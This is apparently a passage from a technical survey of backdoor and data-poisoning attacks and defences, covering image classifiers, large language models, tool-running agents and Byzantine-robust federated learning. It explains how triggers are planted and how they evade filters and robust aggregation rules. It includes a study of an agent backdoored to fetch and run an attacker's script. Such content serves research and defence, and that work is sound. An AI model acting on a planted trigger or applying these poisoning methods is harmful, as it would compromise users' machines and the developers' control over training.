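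The sunglasses could also be faint in the training images. Chen and colleagues mixed the trigger $k$ into an image $x$ at a chosen strength $\alpha$:

$$x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)\,x$$

For the sunglasses, they applied this only to the pixels the glasses cover. At $\alpha = 0.2$, a person looking through the training images would struggle to see the glasses. The attacker then wears the real sunglasses in front of the camera, which corresponds to $\alpha = 1$. Again, 57 poisoned images were enough for more than 90% success.

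Fifty-seven images are less than 0.01% of the training set, but they would be about 11% of the images labeled as the chosen person if that person started with the average of roughly 470. Chen and colleagues drew 90 images per person in each pass through the data, so about ten of the chosen person's images in each pass would be poisoned.

### Why clean accuracy barely moves

In the two-class example, $b$ was free because honest images never used it. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, turned this kind of spare room into a definition. Take a family of classifiers, a true labelling rule $h^*$ and a distribution $D$ of ordinary inputs. The *memorization capacity* is the largest number $k$ of separate sets of inputs $X_1, \dots, X_k$ for which the following holds. Whatever labels $b_1, \dots, b_k$ anybody assigns to the sets, the family contains a classifier $\hat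 h$ with

$$\hat h(x) = b_i \ \text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\hat h(x) = h^*(x)\big] = 1$$

The classifier can memorise arbitrary answers for sets of unusual inputs, such as digits with a bright corner pixel, and still be right on ordinary inputs. Manoj and Blum show that, in their framework, this capacity to memorise determines how vulnerable a learning problem is to backdoors. If inputs have many more dimensions than the honest data use, a randomly chosen pattern is very likely to work, so the attacker does not need to know the data.

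They also prove that an attack succeeds, under certain conditions, once the number of poisoned examples is of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}}\left(\text{VC}(H) + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}$ is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, $\delta$ is the probability that the whole attack fails, and $\text{VC}(H)$ is a standard measure of how rich the family of classifiers is. The number of clean examples does not appear, so the poisoned share can be as small as one likes. The proof covers classifiers with two classes and a learner that fits its training data perfectly. It also gives an amount of poison that is enough, which may be much more than an attacker needs.

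This is why ordinary testing misses a backdoor. Test images from the same source as the honest training images also have dark corners, so testing on more of them gives no more information about $b$.

### Triggers with correct labels

Anyone who checks the poisoned images of Gu and colleagues or Chen and colleagues can see the wrong labels, such as a 7 labelled as a 3 or a stranger's photo labelled with somebody else's name. Later attacks avoid these visible errors. In the "clean-label" backdoor, which Turner, Tsipras and Madry proposed in 2018, the attacker takes images that belong to the desired class, alters them slightly so that a network has trouble recognising them, and adds a small patch. The labels are correct, but the network learns the patch because it is now the easiest feature to learn, much as it learns the noise added to make a whole data set unlearnable.

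Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, kept the trigger out of the training images altogether. Suppose the attacker wants stop signs with a sticker to pass as speed-limit signs. The attacker starts from a speed-limit photograph $x_b$ and solves

$$\min_x \; \lVert f(x) - f(\tilde x)\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x - x_b \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

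Here $\tilde x$ is a stop sign with the sticker, $f$ gives the network's internal representation of an image, and the constraint limits how much any colour value may change. The resulting image still looks like a speed-limit sign and carries that label, but its internal representation is close to that of the stickered stop sign. When the victim retrains the last layer, the decision boundary moves so that both images fall in the speed-limit class. The attack depends on $f$, so the attacker needs the victim's network or a very similar one.

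In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2021, first released in 2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues tested how much such conditions matter. When they rebuilt the original experiments, the clean-label attack succeeded 86% of the time and the hidden-trigger attack 69%. They then put both through a common test, with pixel changes of at most 8/255, a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, randomly chosen classes and then-current networks. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned, the clean-label attack succeeded 1% to 6.5% of the time and the hidden-trigger attack 2.7% to 10%. On a second set of images, neither attack succeeded more than 3% of the time.

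A single change to the test setup could greatly reduce an attack's success. Replacing the original experiment's older network with a ResNet-18 cut the hidden trigger's success rate to as little as 18%. The benchmark admits only correctly labelled images with small changes, so it doesn't test mislabelled images like those in *BadNets*. Its results do undermine the idea that an attacker can easily achieve a high success rate with poisoned images that pass inspection.

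Schwarzschild and colleagues also varied the size of the training set while keeping the poisoned share at 1%, and saw no consistent trend in attack success. Their conclusion, which looks better in hindsight, was that a percentage is a poor measure of an attacker's budget.

### Searching the training data

A defender who has the training data can try to find and delete the poisoned examples. Manoj and Blum show that, under certain assumptions, this is nearly equivalent to learning a classifier that resists the trigger, so filtering the data may be no easier.

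*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Madry, 2018) describes the best-known search for poisoned examples. The defender first trains a network on the suspect data. Then, for each label, the defender collects the network's internal representations of all examples with that label, subtracts their average and finds the direction along which they vary most. Examples that lie far out in this direction are suspected of being poisoned, so the defender removes them and trains again.

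Suppose a class has 950 clean examples and 50 poisoned ones. Both groups have a variance of 1 along most directions, but their means are 10 units apart along one direction. The gap adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 10² = 4.75 to the variance in that direction, so that direction stands out, and the poisoned examples score far above the rest. If the gap is only 1 unit, it adds less than 0.05, and the search will probably pick the wrong direction.

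Tran and colleagues found a large gap in their experiments. The method often removed every poisoned example, and after retraining the trigger caused hardly more errors than in a clean network. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the same procedure to models that process computer code. Every attack tested on these models reached 100% success with 1% of the data poisoned.

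The hidden-trigger attack largely defeats the search by closing the gap. Saha and colleagues planted 100 poisoned images in a class, identified that class for the filter and let it flag 135 images. It caught none of the poisoned images in most of their tests and about half in its best test. The filter also needs access to the training data, which a federated server does not have. In federated learning, a dishonest client can send the backdoor as an update without any poisoned examples.

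### Reconstructing the trigger from the model

A customer who downloads a finished model has no training data to search. Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, needs only the model and a modest number of clean images. For each label $t$ it looks for the smallest patch that makes the model answer $t$ on all of them:

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta} \; \sum_x \ell\big(f((1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta),\, t\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

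Here $f$ is the whole model, $\Delta$ is the pattern, and the mask $m$ sets how far the pattern replaces the image at each pixel. The last term penalises large masks. Turning every image into a "3" should take a large patch in a model without a backdoor, but a tiny one is enough if somebody has planted a trigger for "3".

Neural Cleanse then checks whether any label has an unusually small mask. For example, if ten labels have masks of sizes 10, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120, the median is 97.5 and the median distance from it is 12.5. Multiplying that distance by 1.48, a constant that makes it comparable to a standard deviation, gives 18.5. The smallest mask is 87.5 below the median, or 4.7 times that figure, and the method flags anything beyond 2. To repair the model, the defender can stamp the reconstructed patch on clean images, keep their correct labels and train the model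 a little further, which teaches it to ignore the patch.

The method assumes that the trigger is small, that it works on all kinds of input and that only a few labels have a trigger. A faint pattern spread over the whole image, like some of Chen's, violates the first assumption. The digit attack in which a 3 becomes a 4 and a 4 becomes a 5 violates the other two, since no single patch sends every image to the same label. Some triggers are natural features, such as a car's green paint, rather than patches.

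### A fixed number of documents

Both defences rely on a fixed list of labels, which a large language model does not have. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text, mostly from the public web. Developers then fine-tune it on much smaller, more carefully chosen data so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests.

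Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the pretraining text, such as the 0.1% in a 2024 study by Yiming Zhang and colleagues. Under that assumption, larger models would seem harder to poison because they train on more text. For a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and ran each combination three times.

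Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary document, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens. Souly and colleagues tested the trigger by giving the finished model 300 openings of ordinary documents, with and without the trigger, and measuring the perplexity of its output, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

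With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents amount to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. At the old figure of 0.1%, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of that length.

The two-class example suggests why the number of poisoned examples could matter more than their share of the data. If training handles the same number of examples at each step, every poisoned example pushes $b$ up by an amount that does not depend on how many clean examples there are, and clean examples never push it back. Real language models share parameters between tasks, so clean text does weaken a backdoor somewhat. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models make up for the dilution by learning from fewer examples. Manoj and Blum's bound grows with the richness of the classifier family, yet here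 the number of poisoned examples needed did not grow across a twentyfold range of model sizes.

The attack has a trigger, like a backdoor, but it makes the output useless, like an availability attack. It is also easy to teach a model to produce gibberish, and the figure of 250 is for this behaviour only.

Smaller experiments by Souly and colleagues on other behaviours point the same way. They made an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German after a trigger, and success again depended on how many poisoned examples it had seen. They also fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the German trigger, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave more than 80% success whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000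 examples in total.

The study does not show that such a backdoor would reach users. Its largest model is far smaller than today's leading ones, and Souly and colleagues did not put the gibberish models through realistic safety training. As a stand-in for that training, they taught the models with the language-switching backdoor to answer German questions in English. About 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the rate fell almost to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. But those examples directly opposed the backdoor's behavior, and a developer who does not know what to look for may have less success.

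### Agents that run commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a more dangerous backdoor from pretraining through later training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. Three stages of clean training then turned each model into an agent that carries out requests by running commands on a computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent was meant to run a command that downloads and executes a script from the attacker's server. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time.

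They compared two triggers. One is a string of rare punctuation marks, which the attacker has to plant in something the agent reads. The other is an ordinary file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear on the victim's machine without being planted. The table shows success rates after all later training. "Any of 32" is the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command.

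| Parameters | File path, single try | File path, any of 32 | Rare string, single try | Rare string, any of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

The headline figure of about 92% is thus the chance of at least one success in 32 tries with the more effective trigger. The rare string succeeded at least once in 32 tries on only 10.5% of prompts. If each try had an independent 1.8% chance on every prompt, that figure would be about 44%, so the successes must cluster on a minority of prompts. Even so, an agent that encounters the same trigger over many sessions gives the attacker many tries.

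All three model sizes were trained on the same text, so the increase down each column comes with model size, not more poison. Ordinary testing did not reveal the backdoor. The 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5% on standard benchmarks with poison and 58.3% without, and poisoned models never produced the command on a separate test of ordinary tasks.

The attack's success depended heavily on how the poison was written. The figures above come from documents that state in prose that the trigger calls for the command, for instance in a note about a software change. Imitation transcripts, in which a user message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command, reached a success rate of only 3.2% with the file path and 0.0% with the rare string at the largest size, even when one success in 32 tries was enough to count. Hu and colleagues suspect that later training easily overwrites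 a habit of replying in a certain way but leaves a false belief in place. A filter that looks for transcripts would miss the more effective prose documents.

Their results limit how far the 250-document finding generalizes. At 0.1%, the poison came to about 500,000 documents. When they cut it to 2,500, still ten times the number that produced gibberish, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts in 32 tries, in a single training run. They did not test smaller amounts with the file path. A near-constant number of poisoned documents may be enough to teach a model a simple behavior, but a specific action that must survive later training seems to need many more.

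### Removing a trigger nobody has found

To repair a model with Neural Cleanse, the defender must first reconstruct the trigger. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing a known backdoor also removes unknown ones. They used eight backdoors and six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Two of the backdoors switched the output to French or German, two made its tone positive or negative, two changed it to upper or lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

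Removing one backdoor took 20 steps of training on ordinary text in which 1% of the samples contained its trigger followed by the normal continuation. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Training on the same kind of text without triggers did not, so further training alone does not explain the effect. Removing one backdoor also suppressed another when the two removals changed the model's internal activity in similar ways.

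Bouger and colleagues propose a kind of vaccination: a developer plants some backdoors on purpose and then removes them, hoping this also removes an attacker's. Their tests give two reasons for caution. Every trigger was a run of three rare words, so the models may have learned to ignore that form, which an ordinary file path doesn't have. Backdoors that made the model output a fixed sentence also mostly survived the removal of the others, and these are the closest in their set to the fixed command that Hu and colleagues planted.

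## Averaging updates from dishonest clients, from 2017

An attacker who wants to lower the accuracy of a federated model can send a false update, which the server averages with the others. Suppose a model has one parameter and ten equally weighted clients, nine of which honestly send the update 1. If the tenth sends −90, the average is −8.1, so the parameter moves in the wrong direction and about eight times as far as it should.

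Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that one client can do this to any weighted sum. If the server combines the updates $u_1, \dots, u_m$ of $m$ clients with fixed non-zero weights $\lambda_i$, a client that knows the other updates can force the result to be any $U$ by sending

$$u_m = \frac{1}{\lambda_m}\Big(U - \sum_{i<m} \lambda_i u_i\Big)$$

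With $U = -8.1$ and all weights equal to 0.1, this gives −90. Different weights don't help unless the server already knows which client's weight to set to zero. A client that cannot see the other updates cannot choose the result exactly, but can still ruin it by sending a very large number.

The median of the same ten numbers is 1, whatever the tenth client sends. Since 2017 researchers have proposed many robust aggregation rules, which try to extend this property to models with millions of parameters.

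### Krum: trusting the update with the closest neighbours

An update to a large model is a long list of numbers, and a set of such lists has no obvious middle. The server could pick the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues point out that this works against one dishonest client but not against two. Suppose eight honest clients send 1, one dishonest client sends 1,000 and the other sends 112, which is the average of all ten numbers. The total squared distance is 887,112 for the update of 112 and 1,010,322 for each honest update, so the server picks 112.

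The fix is to leave the distant updates out of the sum. Blanchard and colleagues named their rule Krum, after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire. The server assumes that at most $f$ of the $m$ clients are dishonest, and then:

1. It measures the squared distance from each update to every other update.
2. It gives each update a score, the sum of its $m - f - 2$ smallest squared distances.
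3. It uses the update with the lowest score and discards the rest.

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2, \qquad \text{output } u_{i^*} \text{ with } i^* = \arg\min_i s(i)$$

Here $N(i)$ is the set of the $m-f-2$ updates nearest to $u_i$. With $f = 2$ in the example, each score covers six neighbours. An honest update has six neighbours at distance 0, so it scores 0, while the update of 112 scores 6 × 111² = 73,926.

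Krum requires $2f + 2 < m$, which allows at most three dishonest clients out of ten. Under this condition, every update's score depends on its distance to at least one honest update, so a dishonest update with a low score has to be fairly close to honest ones.

The proof also makes strong assumptions about the honest clients. Their updates must be independent draws from a single distribution centred on the true gradient $g$, and these draws must not vary too much:

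$$\eta\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \lVert g\rVert, \qquad \eta = \sqrt{2\left(m - f + \frac{f(m-f-2) + f^2(m-f-1)}{m-2f-2}\right)}$$

Here $d$ is the number of parameters, and $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ is the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient. With 2 dishonest clients out of 10, $\eta$ is 6. With 20 out of 100 it is about 36, so this distance must be less than a thirty-sixth of the gradient's length. As training approaches a good model, the gradient shrinks towards zero but the noise generally does not. The theorem therefore guarantees only that training reaches a region where the gradient is small compared with the noise, and Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that dishonest clients can exploit the noise there.

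Krum discards every update but one, which hurts its performance even when every client is honest. A referee for NeurIPS, which published the work later in 2017, noted that Krum lagged far behind simple averaging when no client was dishonest and became useful only once about a third were. A common remedy is Multi-Krum, which averages several low-scoring updates. Blanchard and colleagues sketched a proof for a slow version that repeats the whole selection after each pick, and left a faster version as an open problem. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust.

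### The median and the trimmed mean

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, treated each parameter separately. For parameter $k$, the server takes either the median of the clients' values or a trimmed mean, which leaves out the largest and smallest values:

$$g_k = \operatorname{med}\{u_{1,k}, \dots, u_{m,k}\} \qquad \text{or} \qquad g_k = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)\,m}\sum_{x \in T_k} x$$

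Here $T_k$ is the set of values left after the server removes the largest $\beta$ fraction and the smallest $\beta$ fraction. The trimmed mean requires $\beta$ to be at least as large as the dishonest share $\alpha$, so the server has to guess an upper limit for $\alpha$, whereas the median does not require this guess.

Yin and colleagues also asked how much accuracy this protection costs. Suppose each client holds $n$ examples and the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. The distance between the trained parameters and the best ones is then, for the trimmed mean, of the order of

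$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

The first term is the damage the dishonest clients can do, and the second is the usual error from having only $nm$ examples in total. Yin and colleagues proved that no algorithm can achieve an error of lower order. The median has an extra error of order $1/n$, which matters only when clients hold few examples. With 100 clients and 10,000 examples each, the second term is 0.001, and a dishonest share of 10% adds another 0.001. Recruiting more clients shrinks the second term but not the first.

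The proofs require every example on every honest client to come from the same distribution. For the median, they also require the gradients to have limited variance and skew. For the trimmed mean, they require the stronger condition that extreme gradient values are very rare. For neural networks, whose losses are not convex, Yin and colleagues prove only that training reaches a point where the gradient is small, and the model at that point may still be bad.

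The formula above also leaves out the number of parameters. Under weaker assumptions about the gradients, the error of both rules grows with the square root of that number, according to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022). For a model with a million parameters, this is a factor of 1,000. The best known methods avoid it.

Yin and colleagues split the MNIST digits evenly among 40 machines and made two of them train on wrong labels, with each digit $y$ replaced by $9 - y$. Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.8% with plain averaging, but only to 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean. With ten machines, one of them dishonest, and a small neural network, accuracy fell from 94.3% to 77.3% with averaging, 87.4% with the median and 90.7% with the trimmed mean. The dishonest machines trained on wrong labels but did not choose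 their updates to get past the median.

### Why small shifts get through

All these rules limit how far an update can lie from the others. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that an attacker can succeed while staying within that limit. Honest updates always differ somewhat. Suppose seven honest clients send 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, whose average is 1.0, and three dishonest clients all send the same number. The server sets $f = 3$ for Krum and $\beta = 0.3$ for the trimmed mean.

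| Rule | Three clients send −90 | Three clients send 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −26.3 | 0.91 |
| Median | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Krum | 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1 (tie) | 0.7 or 0.8 (tie) |

The trimmed mean removes the three forged values and the three highest honest ones, so the result is too low whether the forged value is extreme or ordinary. Against the ordinary value, plain averaging is the best of the four rules, because the seven honest clients dilute the forged updates. Krum does worst, because the forged updates are close to one another and the server may use one of them as the entire result.

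A shift of 0.15 in one round is small, but dishonest clients can push in the same direction every round, so their shifts can add up. Honest errors point in different directions from round to round and largely cancel.

Krum's weakness gets worse in large models. Suppose honest updates vary around their average with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ parameters. The squared distance between two honest updates is about $2d\sigma^2$, because both are noisy. An update exactly $0.5\sigma$ from the average in every parameter has no noise of its own, so its squared distance to an honest update is only about $1.25d\sigma^2$. It looks more typical than any honest update, although all its deviations can point in a harmful direction.

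El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault had found a related weakness in 2018. With a million parameters, two honest updates are about 1,414σ apart, and moving a single parameter by 500σ raises that distance only to 1,500σ, so Krum can miss the change. Their rule, Bulyan, therefore runs Krum repeatedly to select a set of updates and then applies a kind of trimmed mean to each parameter. It tolerates only $(m-3)/4$ dishonest clients, and it does not stop small shifts spread over all the parameters.

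Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with 51 machines and a small network that reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. About 20% of the machines were dishonest. They estimated the average and spread of the honest updates from their own data alone, then shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. Accuracy fell by 28% of its original value with plain averaging, 45% with the trimmed mean, 52% with Bulyan and 66% with Krum, leaving Krum at about 20% accuracy. With 5% of the machines dishonest, Krum still lost a third of its accuracy.

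The test shows that a robust rule can make a subtle attack worse, even when honest clients all hold the same kind of data. But a single client can still wreck plain averaging with a huge update. Baruch and colleagues note that an attacker could assign one machine to send such an update in case the server uses no defence.

### Attacks built for a particular rule

Baruch and colleagues used the same forged updates against every rule. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, assumed that the attacker knows the rule, which an operator might well publish to win users' trust. They wrote the attacker's problem as an optimisation in each round:

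$$\max \; s^{\top}(w - w')$$

Here $w$ is the model the server would compute without an attack, and $w'$ is the model it computes with the forged updates. The vector $s$ has an entry for each parameter, +1 if honest training would raise it and −1 if honest training would lower it. The attacker tries to push every parameter in the opposite direction, as far as the aggregation rule allows.

Against the median and the trimmed mean, the attacker does the most damage by placing the forged values beyond the honest ones, on the harmful side. With 20 dishonest clients out of 100 and a trimmed mean that drops 20 values at each end, the server averages the 60 honest values nearest the forged ones. If the honest values follow a bell curve, the result differs from the honest average by about 0.4 standard deviations in every parameter.

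To attack Krum, the attacker makes the forged updates nearly identical. Krum scores each update by its distances to its 78 nearest neighbours, and for a forged update, 19 of these are other forged updates at almost no distance. Only 59 distances to honest updates count towards its score, so it can be further from them than an honest update could be and still be selected. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang had used the same trick against filters for training data, with clusters of identical forged examples.

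Fang and colleagues simulated 100 devices, 20 of them dishonest, with data spread unevenly across the devices. They told the server how many devices were dishonest, as the aggregation rules require. The table shows the error rates of a neural network on MNIST.

| Rule | No attack | Flipped labels | Fitted attack, attacker sees only its own devices | Fitted attack, attacker sees all devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
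| Krum | 11% | 10% | 75% | 77% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| Median | 6% | 16% | 28% | 32% |

Random forged updates had almost no effect. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small clothing pictures, the attack on Krum raised the error from 16% to 90%, the same as guessing at random among ten classes. Attackers who could see the honest devices' updates did little more damage to Krum than those who couldn't, so keeping clients' updates secret from one another would not have helped much.

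These results do not contradict the theorems. Fang and colleagues point out that an error "of the order of" $1/\sqrt{n}$ may be 1 or 100 times $1/\sqrt{n}$, because the proofs do not fix the constant. Their devices also held different mixtures of digits, which violates the theorems' assumption that honest clients draw data from one distribution.

In 2021 Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, turned this into a general method that also works when the attacker does not know the rule. Their Min-Max attack forges an update by shifting the honest average in a harmful direction, while keeping the result no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. In the comparisons they highlight, they report accuracy losses at least 1.5 times those of earlier attacks. In 2026 Zhao, Shi and colleagues, in *Good Gradients Poison Your Model*,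 extended the argument to defences that reduce the weight of suspicious updates instead of excluding them. They argue that an attacker can poison the model from inside any region of acceptable updates.

### Attackers who do not coordinate

In most of these attacks the dishonest clients send matching updates, so they have to communicate in every round. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, consider this a serious obstacle. Controlling 20% of a million phones would mean coordinating 200,000 devices, and the traffic could expose them. Whether anyone could compromise that many phones is disputed. In the *XFED* attack, malware on each device works alone, computing the device's honest update and shifting it in the opposite direction. It estimates how large a shift would pass as normal from how far the shared model moved in past rounds, which every client can see.

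The table gives their results on MNIST with 20% dishonest clients, measured in percentage points of accuracy lost. In the attack by Fang and colleagues, the dishonest clients coordinate and know the rule. In the attack by Baruch and colleagues and in Min-Max, they coordinate without knowing the rule.

| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Baruch and colleagues | Min-Max | Fang and colleagues | XFED |
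|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 95.0% | 5.0 | 17.7 | 85.2 | 81.4 |
| Median | 94.6% | 8.0 | 11.4 | 14.3 | 12.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 94.7% | 6.9 | 13.6 | 21.3 | 15.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 94.6% | 7.7 | 9.1 | 11.9 | 12.5 |

Mouri and colleagues conclude that federated learning is much less secure than researchers had believed. Their finding that attackers need not communicate removes one practical barrier. But in the table, the older rules work fairly well, limiting XFED's damage to 12–15 points, against 81 with plain averaging. Several newer defences lost about 80 points. Mouri and colleagues themselves recommend Multi-Krum when fewer than 20% of clients are dishonest and the server has no trusted data.

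The older rules gave less protection on harder tasks. On CIFAR-10, XFED lowered accuracy by 22 points with Multi-Krum, 26 with the median and 51 with the trimmed mean. Baruch and colleagues had also found CIFAR-10 easier to attack than MNIST. They attributed this to honest clients' updates differing more when the task is hard, which gives the attacker more room to alter its own.

### How uneven data give cover

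Honest clients disagree most when they hold different kinds of data. Suppose six hospitals see mostly adults and send the update 0, while four see mostly children and send 10. All ten are honest and the right answer is the average, 4, but the median is 0. A rule that protects against outliers can also discard honest updates from a minority of clients. Mouri and colleagues saw a related effect in a test on shopping records. As they made the clients' data more uneven, accuracy fell even without an attack, which was the only reason the attacks appeared to do less harm.

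Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proved in 2022, in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, that part of this problem has no solution. For example, a server might receive 0 from nine clients and 10 from the tenth. If the tenth client is dishonest, the right answer is 0. If it is an honest hospital with unusual patients, the right answer is 1, the average of all ten. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so whatever number it chooses is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them.

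In general, let a share $\delta$ of the clients send a value that lies $G$ away from the rest. The two possible right answers are then $\delta G$ apart. If everyone is honest, the clients' mean squared distance from their average is $\zeta^2 = \delta(1-\delta)G^2$. The server's squared error in the worse case is therefore at least

$$\frac{(\delta G)^2}{4} = \frac{\delta\,\zeta^2}{4(1-\delta)}$$

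In the example, $\zeta^2$ is 9 and the formula gives 0.25, the square of 0.5. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proved the corresponding result for training as a whole. For any server algorithm, there are cases in which the squared length of the final gradient, which should be zero, is at least of order $\delta\zeta^2$.

In Yin and colleagues' setting, honest clients differed only by chance, and the damage shrank as each client gathered more examples. By contrast, a children's hospital and a general hospital will still differ even if each collects ten times as many records, so $\zeta^2$ does not go to zero.

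Existing rules also do worse than this minimum. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves a guarantee for a slightly altered Krum that holds even if honest clients' data differ. The squared distance between the server's choice and the honest average is at most

$$6\left(1 + \frac{f}{m-2f}\right)$$

times the honest updates' mean squared distance from their own average. With one dishonest client out of ten the factor is 6.75, while the unavoidable error in the hospital example is about 0.03 times the spread. Bareilles and colleagues have since tightened the bounds for Krum.

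Karimireddy, He and Jaggi propose a simple improvement in which the server groups the clients at random, averages the updates within each group and applies a robust rule to the group averages. Averages of two hospitals' updates differ less than the updates of single hospitals, so dishonest clients have less variation to hide in. But each dishonest client corrupts its whole group's average. If ten clients form five pairs, one dishonest client corrupts a fifth of the rule's inputs instead of a tenth.

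### Flipped labels and forged updates

The stronger attacks in this section are all forms of model poisoning. The simplest form of data poisoning in federated learning is label flipping, in which dishonest clients change the labels on their own examples. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020), Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues had clients relabel one class of images as another. Even a small share of dishonest clients substantially reduced accuracy, mostly on the class under attack.

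Label flipping can hurt a server that averages, as tests by Yin and colleagues also showed, but it does much less against robust rules. In Fang and colleagues' MNIST test, it barely affected Krum and the trimmed mean, though it raised the median's error by 10 percentage points. The exception was a data set of 5,000 images of tissue from patients with colorectal cancer, where 100 devices had only about 40 training images each. There, it raised the error from 17% to 37% with the trimmed mean and from 29% to 43% with Krum, but had no effect on the median. That setup is closer to a federation of small clinics than the MNIST test is.

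Whether data poisoning is weaker in principle depends on the model. In a linear regression with squared error, an example with input $x$ and label $y$ produces the gradient $(w \cdot x - y)\,x$. An attacker can make unmodified training code compute any desired gradient $g$ from a single forged example, with $x = g/\lVert g\rVert$ and $y = w\cdot x - \lVert g\rVert$. For instance, if the model has one parameter, currently 2, the example $x = 1$, $y = -48$ produces a gradient of 50.

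This does not work for a classifier with a fixed list of labels. In a two-class logistic regression on MNIST images, the gradient from one example is never longer than the image, which has 784 pixels between 0 and 1 and so a length of at most 28. Adding more forged examples does not help, because the client averages their gradients. A client that forges its update can send one of any length.

*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, by Farhadkhani and colleagues, generalised the regression case in 2022. They studied personalised federated learning, in which each client keeps its own model and the system ties it to a shared one. They proved that if such a system learns reliably from honest data, an attacker can achieve with poisoned data whatever it could achieve with forged gradients. Linear and logistic regression meet this condition. Impossibility results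 about forged updates, like the one on uneven data, therefore also apply to data poisoning in these systems.

In 2025 Boudou and colleagues found a difference between the two when they looked at how well a trained model does on new examples. They measured stability, which is how much the model's loss on any example can change if somebody replaces one honest training example. A stable model performs about as well on new data as on its training data. With $f$ dishonest clients out of $m$, they proved that data poisoning worsens stability by an amount of the order of

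$$\frac{f}{m-f}$$

for algorithms that are otherwise as robust as possible, while forged updates can worsen it by at least the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{f}{m-2f}}$$

With 10 dishonest clients out of 100, the two expressions come to about 0.11 and 0.35. With one out of 100, they come to 0.01 and 0.10, so the gap is relatively larger when dishonest clients are rare. Both leave out constants, so the ratios are only rough.

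## A backdoor planted by a single client, 2018

Blanchard and colleagues proved in 2017 that one dishonest client can force a weighted sum of updates to any value if it knows what the other clients send. They considered an attacker who wants to ruin the model. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues showed that the forced value can be a working model that contains a backdoor. Late in training, the attacker can do this without knowing the other updates.

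### Why poisoned training on one client fails

The obvious way to plant a backdoor is to follow Gu and colleagues' recipe on one phone and send the resulting update. The server then computes

$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(L_i - G^t\big)$$

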